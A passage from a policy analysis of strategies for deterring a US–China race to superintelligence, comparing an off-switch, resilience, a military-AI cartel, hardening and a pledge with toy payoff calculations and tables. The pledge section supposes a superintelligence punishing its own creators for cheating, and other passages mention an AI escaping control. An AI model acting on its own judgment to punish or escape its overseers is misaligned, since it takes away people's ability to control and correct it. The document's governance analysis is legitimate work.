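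The United States would have to let China hold a key to American data centres, and China would have to let the United States hold a key to Chinese ones. Companies would be selling computing that a foreign government could turn off. Neither government is known to have proposed such an arrangement. As a more modest start, the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends using the US–China dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures.

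Two governments that trusted each other enough to share an off-switch would already be close to agreeing not to race. A shared off-switch is therefore more plausible as a result of successful deterrence than as a way to fix deterrence that is failing.

### Resilience in place of sabotage

Frelinger and Mueller take another approach with AGI Rideout. They want the United States to have a more resilient AI industry and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. They do not try to win the race or slow it down.

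Rideout does not forbid any AI project, so it needs no red line for AI research. It works by making finishing first less valuable. Suppose China values finishing first at 100 because it expects that this would let it dominate the United States. If American resilience reduces that value to 40, and China values holding back at 50, it has no reason to race even if nobody threatens it. American resilience can lower the value of finishing first, but the value of holding back depends largely on whether China itself feels safe. Resilience would therefore restrain both countries only if both had it.

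The main uncertainty is whether defences could keep up with new weapons. If a rival introduces a new kind of weapon every two years and the United States needs six months to counter each one, the United States is exposed a quarter of the time. If AI makes the rival's research four times as fast, a new weapon arrives every six months and the United States is always exposed, unless AI speeds up its defences too. Resilience also does little to stop a government from building an AI that nobody can control.

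Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts: the mutual pledge not to attack AI projects, good intelligence about AI progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and resilience throughout society. The United States and China could also cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace, because it relies on a constant threat to strike first. He wants each country to keep enough ways of retaliating that no attacker could expect an AI-enabled attack to go unpunished. He also expects the more immediate dangers to be separate incidents that strikes on data centres would do nothing to prevent, such as a criminal attack on a power grid or an AI that escapes control.

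Two parts of the plan conflict. Mazarr wants America to learn as much as it can about Chinese AI, but he also suggests hiding and dispersing parts of America's own AI infrastructure. If China did the same, each side would know less about the other and have more reason to fear a secret breakthrough. Mazarr expects progress to be too gradual for this to matter much, but if he is wrong, a government that had promised not to attack would have to break its promise or hope that its defences held.

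Washington could begin Rideout without Beijing's agreement, an advantage over every plan that needs a treaty. Mazarr's pledge would need a matching one from Beijing, and neither country has made such a pledge. Both plans would impose costs on companies. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that American companies may resist giving up efficiency for resilience, and that the government has limited influence over them. RAND has since argued that resilience could become a commercial advantage if damaging AI incidents become more common.

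For now, the wider American economy seems to be moving the other way. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), warns that AI is becoming essential to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can protect against the risks.

### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that states would accept inspections of AI itself. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they propose controlling how states build AI into weapons instead. The leading states and companies would form a cartel with rules that make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI. For example, military systems might carry cryptographic watermarks, run on special chips and separate networks, and produce explanations of their decisions that people could check.

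The cartel would audit these systems and supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed its rules. Vaynman and Volpe think a deal between Washington and Beijing alone would be too narrow, because other states and private companies also have important capabilities. Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporters that formed over worries about unfair commercial competition and later worked to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It kept India from buying sensitive technology until India won an exemption in 2008.

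Companies have joined similar arrangements for several reasons. Sellers of wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council can charge more for it. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because being shut out of regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Diamond traders in the Kimberley Process, which tries to keep diamonds from financing wars, benefit from customs checks they could not organise themselves. An AI cartel could likewise reward companies with government contracts. This would help with a weakness of MAIM, which threatens a country but gives its private companies little direct reason to stop.

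The cartel would do much less about an intelligence recursion. A company could automate all its research without building a weapon, so it would not break the rules. Vaynman and Volpe also say that cooperation becomes possible only if cheaters cannot keep a secret advantage for long or gain much from it, and if reaching AGI first does not let a state eliminate its rivals. MAIM is meant to prevent an emergency in which these assumptions fail. The cartel could therefore make an ordinary arms competition safer, but it would be weakest in that emergency.

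Vaynman and Volpe also assume that companies will make breakthroughs fairly visible for commercial reasons. OpenAI's October release of mathematics gives this some support, although the company chose when to publish.

To form the cartel, Washington and Beijing would have to agree on standards for some of their most secret weapons and persuade their companies to follow them. No such cartel exists, and Vaynman and Volpe leave its detailed rules to a later study.

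### Threatening the saboteur

The strategy of hardening and massive retaliation that Wildeford and Delaney describe abandons mutual restraint. It appeals to American leaders because it keeps open the possibility of a decisive victory, which they would have to give up under MAIM. It also needs no agreement with China.

A defender of MAIM who commented on their article called the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening", because it can protect a data centre without physical reinforcement. The commenter considered it plausible but destabilising. If China believed the threat, it would lose its main way to stop an American project and would have more reason to race, to hide its own work or to attack before the protection was complete. If China didn't believe the threat and sabotaged a project, an American president might have to choose between a major war and an embarrassing retreat.

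The US government has not adopted this strategy for AI, but some American analysts want it to prepare for offensive action. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report by Jacob Stokes that urges the United States to prepare for possible strikes on Chinese data centres. Such preparations would make an American threat more believable. Combined with strong protection at home, they would also make deterrence one-sided, since only the United States could then stop the other country's projects.

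### Asking a future AI to punish cheats

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) suggests that the superintelligence itself could punish cheaters. States, companies and the public would declare in advance that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained by cheating. If the AI built by cheating shared ordinary human values and learned of the cheating, it could withhold rewards from its creators or punish them. If enough people supported the declaration, it would probably appear in the AI's training data, and the developers would find it hard to hide from the AI.

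This removes the need to detect a project before it finishes, because the punishment would come afterwards from a system able to discover what had happened. A government would not even need to be sure that the AI would punish it. Suppose cheating successfully is worth 100 and holding back is worth 20. If the AI would impose a loss of 150 on a cheat, and the government puts the chance of this at a, cheating is worth

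100 − 150a.

The government should hold back if a is above about 53%. If the punishment were 300, a chance above about 27% would be enough.

A government willing to race is very unlikely to put the chance so high. It would probably try to build an AI that followed its orders regardless of earlier promises. Manheim replies that such a system would be untrustworthy and therefore disastrous for its creators too. The warning is reasonable, but an ambitious leader might see obedience as the purpose of the project. The pledge could even encourage developers to remove the sense of fairness it relies on.

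Manheim does not present the pledge as sufficient. Governments would still have to agree on the rules, and the pledge would only add a reason to keep them. Washington, Beijing and the companies would give up very little by endorsing it, so an endorsement would be weak evidence of their intentions. None of them is known to have endorsed it.

### How the proposals compare

The ratings in the table reflect whether each proposal helps deter a state from making a bid for superintelligence. "Mixed" means the proposal helps in one way and hurts in another.

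| Condition | Earlier line | Verification and off-switch | AGI Rideout | Resilient Equilibrium | Cartel | Hardening and retaliation | Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No way around the line | Helps | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 2. Crossing can be detected | Helps | Helps | Unchanged | Mixed | Unchanged | Hurts | Helps |
| 3. Line is clear | Helps | Helps | Unchanged | Hurts | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
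| 4. Capability is believable | Helps | Helps | Hurts | Hurts | Unchanged | Hurts | Helps |
| 5. Will is believable | Hurts | Helps | Hurts | Hurts | Unchanged | Hurts | Mixed |
| 6. Loss outweighs gain | Mixed | Helps | Mixed | Mixed | Helps | Hurts | Helps |
| 7. State responds to costs | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Helps | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Verification with a shared off-switch does best at meeting the conditions that fail, but it also requires the most trust, and it depends on technology that nobody has built. Drawing the line earlier is the only proposal that makes it harder to reach the dangerous act without first crossing a line. The cartel helps with condition 6 because a state that can recognise its rival's military AI has less to fear from holding back.

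The three proposals that protect AI projects score badly because the table rates proposals on whether they restrain AI development, while these three are mainly meant to deter attacks. This is easier in one respect, because everyone can recognise a missile strike on a data centre, although covert sabotage is still hard to identify. Preventing attacks may matter more than preventing a bid for superintelligence if Mazarr is right that no country will gain sudden dominance. But if MAIM's proponents are right that one might, a government that protected every project could lose its last chance to stop the most dangerous one.

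### Hardening against mutual vulnerability

Mueller states the basic conflict in the collection by Kreps and colleagues: "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." Protection makes a project safer from justified attacks as well as mistaken ones.

To see how sharp the conflict is, suppose stopping a real bid for superintelligence would avert a harm of 100, and an attack would do the attacker an expected harm of 10. The rival detects and responds to 90% of crossings, and adds a punishment of 10 each time it responds. Holding back is worth 20 to the state with the project. The table shows what happens as that state hardens its data centres.

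| Chance that sabotage works | How sure the rival must be before attacking | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 10 |
| 50% | 20% | 46 |
| 25% | 40% | 68.5 |
| 10% | No alarm is enough | 100 |

With the figures from the earlier example of false alarms, no amount of hardening both prevents most mistaken attacks and preserves deterrence. In that example, alarms were true 32% of the time under weak monitoring and 83% of the time under better monitoring. Without hardening, the rival would attack on either kind of alarm. If hardening cuts the chance of successful sabotage to 25%, the rival attacks only on alarms from the better monitoring, so most mistaken attacks disappear. But racing is then worth 68.5, more than three times as much as holding back. Sabotage has to work at least 79% of the time to deter racing, and at that level the rival would also attack on alarms from the weak monitoring.

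Making an attack worse for the attacker works better than making it less likely to succeed. If sabotage still works 90% of the time but the attacker loses 40 instead of 10, the rival needs to be at least 44% sure that the other state is racing before it attacks. It then ignores weak alarms but acts on strong ones, which still makes racing unattractive. A state could move toward this by protecting its projects against low-risk, deniable sabotage while leaving them exposed to an open strike. Better attribution would also help by making secret attacks riskier, and Mueller considers it clearly desirable under any strategy. An off-switch that halts both countries' projects would have a similar effect without missiles.

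The cost of an attack to the rival has to stay within limits. In this example, if the cost is below about 29, the rival will attack even on weak alarms. If it is above about 75, the rival will not attack even on strong ones, so its threat is not credible. An open strike between nuclear powers could easily exceed the upper limit.

Hardening also takes time, which gives a rival reason to attack during construction, before anyone has crossed a red line. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a project will eventually become a bid for dominance, which would do it 100 units of harm. While sabotage has a 50% chance of working, an attack would avert 15 units of expected harm, more than the 10 units the rival would lose by attacking. Once the project is underground and sabotage has only a 10% chance of working, an attack would avert only 3 units.

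The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that a state could threaten any rival that tries to build a large underground data centre. Construction on that scale would make a better red line than automated research in that it is much easier to see and describe. But the state would be threatening to attack a building because it was hard to attack, and the rival could reasonably say that it only wanted protection from such threats. An agreement limiting both countries' underground construction would be easier to justify, especially if they made it before either started digging.

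Governments can also protect their societies without protecting their most dangerous AI projects. Stronger power grids, better disaster recovery and more secure nuclear forces would all make a rival's progress less frightening, and none of them would stop the rival from sabotaging a recursion. Mueller observes that many resilience measures threaten nobody. Protecting society in this way is probably the best way to combine MAIM with resilience, but if a hospital and a frontier AI project rely on the same data centre, a government cannot protect one and leave the other exposed. Companies would have to move the most dangerous research to sites used for nothing else, and they have little commercial reason to do so.
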